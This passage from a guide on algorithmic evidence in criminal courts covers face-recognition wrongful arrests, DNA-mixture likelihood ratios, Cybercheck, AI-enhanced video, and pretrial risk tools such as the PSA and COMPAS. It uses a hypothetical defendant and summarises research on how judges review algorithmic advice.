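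The association of police and crime commissioners for England and Wales said it knew of no individual case in which this bias had caused harm, though "more by luck than design". *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes that statement and offers Choudhury's arrest in January 2026, which followed a face match, as a counterexample. This arrest alone cannot show that the bias caused the error, because the program makes false matches in every group.

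A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet limits police to algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group but leaves the percentage blank for each force to set. Even a high minimum would be a poor guide to how accurately an algorithm can match a face from four seconds of video shot above a pharmacy door, unless the test used similar images.

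### Where the human checks failed

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, lists fourteen people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. By June 2026 the ACLU knew of fifteen. A Kentucky case not on the ACLU's list brings the total to at least sixteen.

Police do not publish how many arrests follow face searches, so an error rate cannot be calculated from these cases. The number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known cases suggest, since a suspect may never learn that police ran a search. Many of the known victims had unusually good proof of innocence, such as living hundreds of miles away. Dolan lives nearby, has a conviction for theft and used to deliver to the pharmacy, so he would find it much harder to clear his name.

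The case of Robert Dillon, who unlike Ray Dolan is a real person, shows how several checks can fail in a row. The details come from his lawsuit against the police. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security video on a computer screen, and police apparently used those dim, angled pictures for the face search. A sergeant in another agency ran the search and reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the program had returned or how they had scored.

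The investigating officer had good reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When the officer phoned him, Dillon said that he had never been to the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date. The suspect had apparently ordered through an app, but the police never asked McDonald's for the order records.

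Instead, the police showed the manager a line-up of six photographs. More than two months had passed, and she had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. She still wrote that she was "100%" sure the man was Dillon. The police never showed the girl any photographs. The officer's warrant application included the 93 per cent figure and the manager's choice. As the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) notes, the application did not mention the regular customer, Dillon's denial or the plate search. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

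In other cases too, the person who ran the search sometimes did not understand the result, or nobody knew who had run it. In *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), a collection of testimony to the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the ACLU described a Detroit crime analyst who testified about his department's software but could only assume that the number under each photograph was the score. In Maryland, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national mailing list, and somebody on the list named Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Two of the three police forces involved heard only that the suspect had been "recognized", and Williams spent six months in jail.

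More often, investigators had evidence against the match and ignored it. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to somebody else.

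Line-ups contributed to more than half of the fifteen arrests. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reports that Orlando police arrested Beau Burgess in August 2025 after a face-recognition search matched him through a decades-old mugshot and a hotel employee then picked him out. Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail after a Jacksonville Sheriff's Office search and a line-up. Prosecutors dropped his charges in May 2026.

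Written warnings did not prevent these arrests. Orlando and Jacksonville Beach both had policies that described a face match as only an investigative lead. Neither policy, as quoted in these cases, specified what further evidence officers needed, so an officer who adds a line-up may sincerely believe he has followed the rule. Detroit and Indiana now have a more useful rule, which bars police from arresting someone based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

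Lawsuits may also change police behaviour. Biometric Update reports in *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* that a Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail. Angela Lipps is seeking $10 million after US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). A suit in Reno concerns a match from a private security system. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers.

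The clearest ruling so far came in November 2026 in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the Kentucky case. A face match had put Alain Vizcay Osorio at the centre of a cheque-fraud investigation, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge decided only that the suit could continue. He did not have to decide the question that matters most to Dolan, whether a line-up built around the match would count as corroboration.

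### How DNA software reaches a million

Forensic laboratories examine DNA at about twenty places where people often differ. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent, so three people can leave up to six. The variants appear as peaks on a chart, and taller peaks usually mean more DNA. In a small sample, some variants do not show up, and copying the DNA adds small false peaks. For these reasons, no analyst could separate the mixed DNA on the crowbar into individual profiles by eye.

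The software tries a huge number of possible explanations for the chart. Each one specifies which variants the three people had and how much DNA each left. It calculates what chart each explanation would produce and gives more weight to explanations whose charts fit the real one better.

It then compares the results with Dolan's profile. Suppose the software gives a 60 per cent probability that the main contributor had Dolan's pair of variants at one place, and 5 per cent of the population has that pair. The evidence at that place is 12 times as probable if Dolan was the contributor as if a stranger was (0.60 divided by 0.05). The places are roughly independent, so the software multiplies their ratios. Six places with a ratio of 12 each would give a likelihood ratio of almost 3 million.

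A likelihood ratio does not give the odds that Dolan left the DNA. Those also depend on the odds before the test, as Bayes' rule states:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before the test Dolan was just one of about 100,000 men who might have left the DNA, so the odds that he left it were about 1 to 100,000. If the software reports a likelihood ratio of 1 million, the odds that he left it become 10 to 1. That is a probability of about 91 per cent, which leaves a 1 in 11 chance that somebody else did.

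A prosecutor who told the jury that the odds were a million to one that Dolan was the source would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy. This means confusing the probability of the evidence if Dolan is not the source with the probability that he is not the source, given the evidence. The two can be very different, just as most judges are lawyers but few lawyers are judges. Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake by arguing that some 340 people in the United States could produce a one-in-a-million result, so Dolan is only one of 340 suspects. This is a mistake because almost all of those people were nowhere near the pharmacy, so they are not realistic suspects.

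Unlike the line-up, the DNA result can confirm the face match, because looking like the burglar does not make Dolan's DNA more likely to match, unless the two are close relatives. If he began as a random candidate from the search of 10 million photographs, the odds that the DNA is his would start at about 1 to 132, and a ratio of 1 million would raise them to about 7,500 to 1.

However, the jury has to decide whether Dolan committed the burglary. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that he innocently left DNA on the crowbar while delivering stock. Even if the burglar was certain to leave DNA, finding Dolan's there is then only about 50 times as probable if he is the burglar as if he is not. With the same starting odds, the chance that he is guilty is about 27 per cent. His delivery job might also make him a more likely suspect to begin with, since he knew the building, so a jury would need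 to consider both effects, which the software cannot do.

The ratio itself may also be wrong. It depends on how many people the analyst assumes contributed, how common each variant is in the population, and how the software models missing and false peaks. In 2023 William Thompson described a federal case in which two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same sample. Both results supported the conclusion that the suspect had not contributed, but one program gave a ratio of 24 and the other gave a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. Jurors might weigh the evidence very differently depending on which figure they heard.

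In 2016 a US presidential science council found adequate evidence of reliability only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. Laboratories have since published tests on mixtures of up to six people. But a 2021 draft review by NIST concluded that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were across different kinds of mixture. Dolan's lawyer should therefore ask for test results on samples with as many contributors and as little DNA as the one from the crowbar.

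A judge should not assume that the laboratory's witness can explain the software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that many experts who present computer results understand the software only in general terms. Roth also pointed out that DNA-mixture programs do not need machine learning to produce likelihood ratios. A judge who closely examines only products sold as AI could miss these programs.

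### Cybercheck's invisible sources

Cybercheck, made by the Canadian company Global Intelligence, was supported by much less evidence than face-recognition or DNA software. Police and prosecutors from Colorado to New York used it in murder cases. The company said the software used machine learning to search public online information and work out where a suspect had been. Defence lawyers objected that its methods were opaque and that no independent party had checked them, according to a May 2024 NBC News report archived by the AI Incident Database.

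Adam Mosher, founder of the company behind Cybercheck, testified at a 2022 murder trial that the tool had run about 2,900 searches for suspects' locations and that only one had been wrong. About 1,900 of those searches were for past locations. Confirming those results would have required reliable records of where the people had been, and police with such records would have had little need for Cybercheck. Its reports also included details that public sources do not normally contain, such as a phone connecting to a particular Wi-Fi network.

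The company behind ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunshots, has advertised 97 per cent accuracy on a similarly weak basis. The ACLU told the evidence committee that the figure is calculated by counting every alert as correct unless a police customer reports a mistake. Chicago's inspector general found that police found no evidence of a gun-related incident after about 91 per cent of alerts. Some of those alerts may have been genuine, since a gunman may leave no evidence, but a lack of evidence does not justify counting them as correct.

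In October 2024 WIRED reported that Cybercheck had supplied evidence in high-profile cases that was demonstrably wrong or impossible to verify by other means. In a murder case in Akron, Ohio, the lawyer for a defendant named Mendoza asked for a hearing on its reliability. WIRED also reported that prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence two days before the hearing and later withdrew it from three more cases. Mendoza eventually pleaded guilty, so the software's weakness does not show that he was innocent. In another Akron murder case, a court excluded Cybercheck evidence against Javion Rankin after Mosher withheld the source code, according to the AI Incident Database.

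The police could have tested Cybercheck cheaply before using it. They could have had it try to locate fifty volunteers whose movements they already knew, mixed in with some invented people, and compared the results with the truth. The company would not have had to reveal its code for such a test.

### The enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

Defendants also offer unreliable machine evidence. Prosecutors in Washington State accused Joshua Puloka of shooting three people dead outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and he claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with AI software, but in March 2024 the trial judge refused to allow it.

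A traditional method of enlarging a video fills the gaps between pixels by averaging their neighbours, which gives a larger picture but no new detail. AI enhancement adds detail by predicting what was probably there, based on other videos in its training data. The prosecution's expert said that Puloka's enhanced video had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so software had supplied at least fifteen of every sixteen. He also found that the software had changed the shapes and colours of some objects.

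The details added to the video resemble a language model's fabricated citations, because both are plausible guesses that look real. A dark smudge near somebody's hand might become a gun or a phone, and jurors could not tell which pixels the camera had recorded. The judge found that forensic video analysts had not accepted the method and that the altered video might confuse the jury, but Puloka could still use the original.

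The ruling does not mean that every enhanced video is unreliable. Brightening a whole frame, for example, adds no content. MacKenzie wants the lawyer who offers an enhanced video to show how the software changed it, whether the software could have added content, and whether the result fairly represents the original. That requires keeping the original file and recording the enhancement program, its version and its settings. Using an enhanced still as the probe image in a face search is also risky, because the search program might match a face that the enhancement software partly generated.

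### What to ask about any machine result

A lawyer or judge does not need to be a programmer to test evidence of this kind. In Dolan's case, these questions would reveal most of the problems:

- What exactly went into the program? Dolan's lawyer needs the original video and the still that the detective used, along with any edits. For the DNA, she needs the laboratory's charts and the number of contributors it assumed.
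- What does the number measure? A match score measures similarity, and a likelihood ratio compares two explanations. If the witness calls either one the probability that Dolan is guilty, the witness has misunderstood it.
- Which explanations did the comparison leave out? Perhaps the DNA came from his brother, or from an ordinary delivery.
- Who tested this version of the program, and on what? The samples should resemble the evidence in the case, and the testers should have known the right answers. The settings matter too, since a police force can lower a threshold after the test.
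- What else did the program return? She should see all twenty candidates and their scores, and find out whether anybody investigated the other nineteen.
- How many people could have done it before anyone considered the result? A search of millions of people needs much stronger evidence than a comparison with one man whom police already had good reason to suspect.
- What evidence against Dolan would still exist if the program had never named him? The detective has a line-up that began with the match, an old conviction and DNA that may have an innocent explanation. She has not yet checked where his phone was at 2:40 that morning.

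## Risk scores, and experiments on human review

Long before the trial, a judge must decide whether Ray Dolan waits for it at home or in jail. The risk score in his court papers is much simpler to calculate than the DNA software's result, and his lawyer can check the sum herself. The harder questions are what the total should mean for him and whether judges make better decisions when they see it.

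### Adding up the points

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the best-known bail tools in the United States. Its original funder, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, explains in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that researchers collected 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and chose the nine facts that best predicted missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the designers apparently estimated how strongly each fact predicted an outcome and rounded the results to whole points. Most risk tools work similarly. The review found only one machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

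The table gives the most points each fact can add, largely from the calculator on Mapping Pretrial Risk, a website about these tools.

| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or under | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
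| Any past conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past violent convictions | – | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 4 | 2 | – |
| Older missed court date | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| **Highest possible total** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

Dolan is 34 and has one old conviction for theft. If he served less than two weeks for it and has no other charge pending, he gets one point in each column. The program converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, and he gets a 2 on both. He does not get the violence flag, which requires four points. By this measure he is a good candidate for release.

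The table leaves out the strength of the burglary case, Dolan's job and whether he can afford the bus to court. A pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest total, more than any past conviction does, although no court has found the defendant guilty of it.

*PSA Requirements* (2022), published by APPR, the project that maintains the tool, forbids courts to combine the three results into one. It also forbids calculating them by hand, because people make mistakes. Each report must show the answers for all nine factors, so that Dolan's lawyer can spot another man's missed court date wrongly entered in Dolan's record.

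The scores are only predictions. Officials in each area draw up a chart that turns them into recommendations for judges, such as release with phone check-ins. Officials could double the number of people recommended for jail by redrawing the chart, without changing any scores.

Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a tool. If 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often measure how frequently a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who later got into trouble than to one who did not. A useless tool would do so half the time, and a perfect one would always do so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found figures between 64 and 73 per cent for six pretrial tools, which is better than guessing but still leaves many individual mistakes. Most studies also count arrests or convictions rather than crimes,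 so a person the police watch closely may look more dangerous than an equally active offender they ignore.

### What the court allowed in *Loomis*

Sentencing judges have to consider punishment as well as risk. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores among other reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

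Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not challenge the tool's scientific validity, because the company would not reveal how it weighed the answers. He also said he had a right to a sentence based on his own conduct, whereas COMPAS relied on the behaviour of groups. His final objection was that the tool wrongly took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could at least check the facts that went into the score, and the court thought that including gender made the tool more accurate. (Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores gender may overstate women's risk.) The court also gave weight to the judge's other reasons for the sentence, as noted in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a summary by equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS.

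But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or to make a sentence longer or shorter, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may use the score to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison.

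Any report containing a COMPAS score must include written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also say that some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its users must keep checking and adjusting it. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, doubted that these warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give the score. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" does not learn how serious the problem is or how much to discount a score of 8 out of 10.

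The method the company kept secret may also have been less valuable than it seemed. COMPAS can draw on 137 pieces of information, but in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched its accuracy with a formula that used only age and the number of past convictions.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the Wisconsin court's warning about race drew on an investigation the news organisation had published two months earlier. Among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of those who were black and 23 per cent of those who were white as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, as a simple example shows.

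Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 100. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend, so it seems to treat both groups alike. The groups differ only in their base rate of reoffending, which is 50 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other.

In the group with the 50 per cent base rate, 50 people reoffend and the tool flags 30 of them. Those 30 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people in all, including 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend. The false-positive rate is therefore 40 per cent.

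In the group with the 30 per cent base rate, the tool flags 30 people, including 18 of the 30 reoffenders. The other 12 are among the 70 people who do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is about 17 per cent. People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in this group as in the group with the lower base rate, even though nobody has deliberately biased the tool.

The general formula is:

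false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − share of flags that are right) ÷ share of flags that are right] × share of reoffenders flagged

If the last two parts are the same for both groups but the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too. Improving the program cannot remove this difference unless its predictions become perfect.

A court could reduce the difference by requiring a higher score before flagging anyone in the group with the higher base rate. But a flag would then mean something different for each group, and two people with identical records could receive different treatment because of their race. US constitutional law makes that very hard to justify.

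Choosing between these kinds of fairness therefore means deciding who should bear the mistakes. A judge who wants a score of 5 to mean the same thing for everyone will care most that the flags are equally reliable. A harmless defendant will care more about his chance of being jailed for nothing, since jail could lose him his job or push him to plead guilty. The victims of people the court wrongly releases also matter, and they often live in the same neighbourhoods as the defendants. Statistics can show how many mistakes of each kind a rule would produce, but legislators and courts have to decide which are acceptable.

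They should also ask where the base rates came from. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 50 and 30 per cent reflects policing. Missed court dates are a safer measure, because courts record them for everyone.

### The outcomes nobody sees

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that decided bail by itself. It could either reduce pretrial failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more failures. In real courts, though, a judge sees the score and then decides, so researchers need to know whether judges do better with a score than without one.

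This is difficult to measure because a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a burglary. A judge who jails many harmless people will see few failures among those she releases, so her record will look excellent.

A randomised trial can get around part of the problem. Suppose researchers give judges a score in 1,000 cases and no score in another 1,000, chosen at random. Each group should contain about the same number of harmless people, although nobody knows how many. If judges release 620 harmless people with the score and 600 without it, they have made about 20 fewer needless detentions with the score. Researchers can estimate this difference without knowing the total number of needless detentions in either group.

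### A trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner (the official who sets bail there) and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA and its recommendation in only a random half of first hearings. The commissioner could release the defendant on a signed promise or require cash bail.

The early results suggested little overall effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2020) found some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases and found that commissioners' decisions agreed with the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when they had. The share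 of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that commissioners paid some attention to the scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But 28 per cent of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of new crimes, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial differences did not change significantly either.

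Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and cash bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If they are right about cash bail, even a perfectly accurate score would have achieved little, because the commissioner's choice seldom affected what defendants did.

The trial may also have missed some of the effect, because the same commissioners handled both kinds of hearing and what they learned from the scores could have influenced their other decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of an experiment can change how strongly judges respond to a score.

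### Virginia's young offenders and Kentucky's cautious judges

Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent felony offenders in the early 2000s, hoping to keep many low-risk people out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative to jail or prison. They had almost the same risk, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

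Overall, however, the number of people behind bars did not fall, and there was no reliable sign that reoffending fell. Judges gave alternative sentences to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended them, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges departed from the scores partly because they were lenient with the young. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises a risk score, but many judges also think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. The scores increased young offenders' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.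 A researcher who counted only reoffending would call many of these judges' decisions mistakes, although the judges may have been applying a principle of punishment that the score left out.

Discretion can also favour the wrong people. Racial gaps in sentencing grew in the Virginia courts that relied most on the scores, partly because judges were more lenient with white offenders than with black offenders who had the same high score. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describes an experiment in which risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones.

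Kentucky's judges responded much more strongly, and a rule change there helps explain why. They already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began to recommend that they not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about half. The state had also begun telling judges to consider the predictions, which some had probably ignored until then. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

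Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges could easily see without software that these defendants were low risk. Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone on an official recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac about a similar worry, since releasing someone who reoffends can damage a judge's career but jailing a harmless person rarely does.

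The increase in lenient decisions may not have lasted. In an earlier study of the same reform, Stevenson found that Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits.

### Judges who overrule the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happens when judges reject an algorithm's recommendation. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

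Angelova and colleagues estimated how the people in jail would have behaved if released, using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released far more than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if everyone had been released, and they repeated the method for groups with different risk scores. Without some such method, anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges could have been doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the people in jail.

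With it, they estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same number of people, and the remaining 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

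Better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers, such as a report that the defendant had threatened a victim. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and whether a defendant could afford bail. They were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

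This result is compatible with the Dane County trial, where the PSA's recommendations would have produced more needless cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions, because the two studies made different comparisons. In the Dane County cases decided without the PSA, its chart would have recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent, while the commissioners imposed it in about 25 per cent. A rule that requires cash from more people will usually require it from more harmless ones. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, so they tested only which was better at choosing whom to release. Their algorithm had also been developed and checked in that city, whereas the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County.

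The Virginia results depend on a different definition of success. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. Sentencing judges may also consider blame, so a decision that increases reoffending is not necessarily wrong.

None of these studies suggests that judges simply obey the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in judges' use of risk tools. In one laboratory study they mention, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But judges who often reject the advice are not necessarily reviewing it well, since most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied rejected it in the wrong cases.

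### When the advice comes in sentences

A judge who disagrees with a risk score can easily ignore it and write her own decision. A language model's output takes more work to reject, because it includes reasons and often a finished draft. Studies of bail scores may therefore underestimate automation bias in newer uses of AI. The judge in Hannah Payne's case signed an order that cited nonexistent law, despite having full power to reject it.

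The recent experiments with language models are more encouraging, but they mostly measured something else. Telkom University reports that in the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, judges resolved more cases and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is some evidence against careless work, though there are many reasons people may not appeal. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, according to The Decoder, so their habits may change as they get used to the tool. In the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, law students also did better with AI.

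The main results of both trials combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. A court that wants to know whether its judges catch errors needs a different experiment. It could give volunteers forty old case files with AI summaries, plant a serious mistake in ten of the summaries and count how many mistakes they find. Half the volunteers might write down their own view before reading the summary, to test whether that helps them find mistakes.

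Jurors are harder to study because courts keep jury discussions secret and tell jurors not to do their own research. Researchers could use mock juries to test whether an AI summary of the evidence changes a verdict, and whether jurors notice when the summary leaves out an alibi.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and add their own biases. A rule requiring human review can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public and allows an agency to adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend.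 When the tool makes a mistake, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

*Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The court accepted a secret formula that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, partly because a judge would read warnings and make the final decision. It did not ask for evidence that the warnings improve how judges use the scores.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the planned form of human review works in practice. The public would then have a chance to examine the evidence and object. Dane County did much of what he recommends by testing the PSA before relying on it everywhere.

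Unaided judges are flawed too, so an imperfect tool with imperfect review might still be an improvement. But an agency should have to demonstrate that improvement, and Dane County's results show that agencies can't assume it. The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm are good evidence that people can add something, though this doesn't help defendants who appear before the other 90 per cent.

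A stronger reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. The PSA does not account for a dying mother or a court notice sent to the wrong address. As the role claim holds, somebody must be able to hear such facts and answer for the decision. Under Green's argument, courts can keep this protection but should stop treating a judge's presence as proof that a tool is safe. The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

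### What a reviewer needs

No trial has changed the conditions of review one at a time, so the evidence about what works comes mainly from comparing courts and judges. It suggests five requirements, and a court that fails to meet one may waste its efforts on the others.

Reviewers need enough time to disagree with a risk score, though more time will not help if they spend it rereading the score. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges had generally decided beforehand from a written report. Even if Dolan's lawyer had explained the delivery job perfectly, the judge might already have decided.

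Independent information is probably more important. A judge who has only the nine facts in the PSA is likely to combine them less consistently than the program does. She can improve on the program only if she has relevant information it lacks, such as that Dolan has a stable address and a sister who will drive him to court. A pretrial officer or defence lawyer usually has to collect and check these facts before the hearing, and needs a caseload small enough to allow it.

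Judges need training on the particular tool they use. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* cites a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges were very familiar with their risk tool. A judge who does not know that a defendant's youth has already raised the score may count it against the defendant a second time. In Pakistan, training seems to have encouraged judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving their text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify.

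Judges also need to learn how their decisions turned out. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they found out after each answer whether they were right. People did considerably worse in later studies that withheld this feedback. Bail judges hear about their worst releases from the newspapers but never find out whom they jailed needlessly. A court could at least send each judge yearly figures on the defendants she released against the tool's advice.

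Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse the advice without facing a penalty or extra work. Every judge in these studies had the legal power to refuse, but judges may be reluctant to use it near an election. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. Paperwork can have a similar but smaller effect, because a judge who must write reasons only when she rejects the score can save time by accepting it. Courts could remove that incentive by requiring a sentence or two of reasons in either case.

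## How a court decides whether AI evidence may be heard

The judge who sets Ray Dolan's bail can use his risk score without anyone proving that the tool works, because the US Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to bail hearings, arrest warrants or sentencing. Dolan's case is in a state court, but most states have modelled their evidence rules on the federal ones. The rules do apply at trial, where the judge can keep an unreliable result from the jury. Most defendants plead guilty instead of going to trial, but a lawyer with a good chance of excluding the DNA result can use that prospect to bargain for a better plea offer.

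### The test for experts

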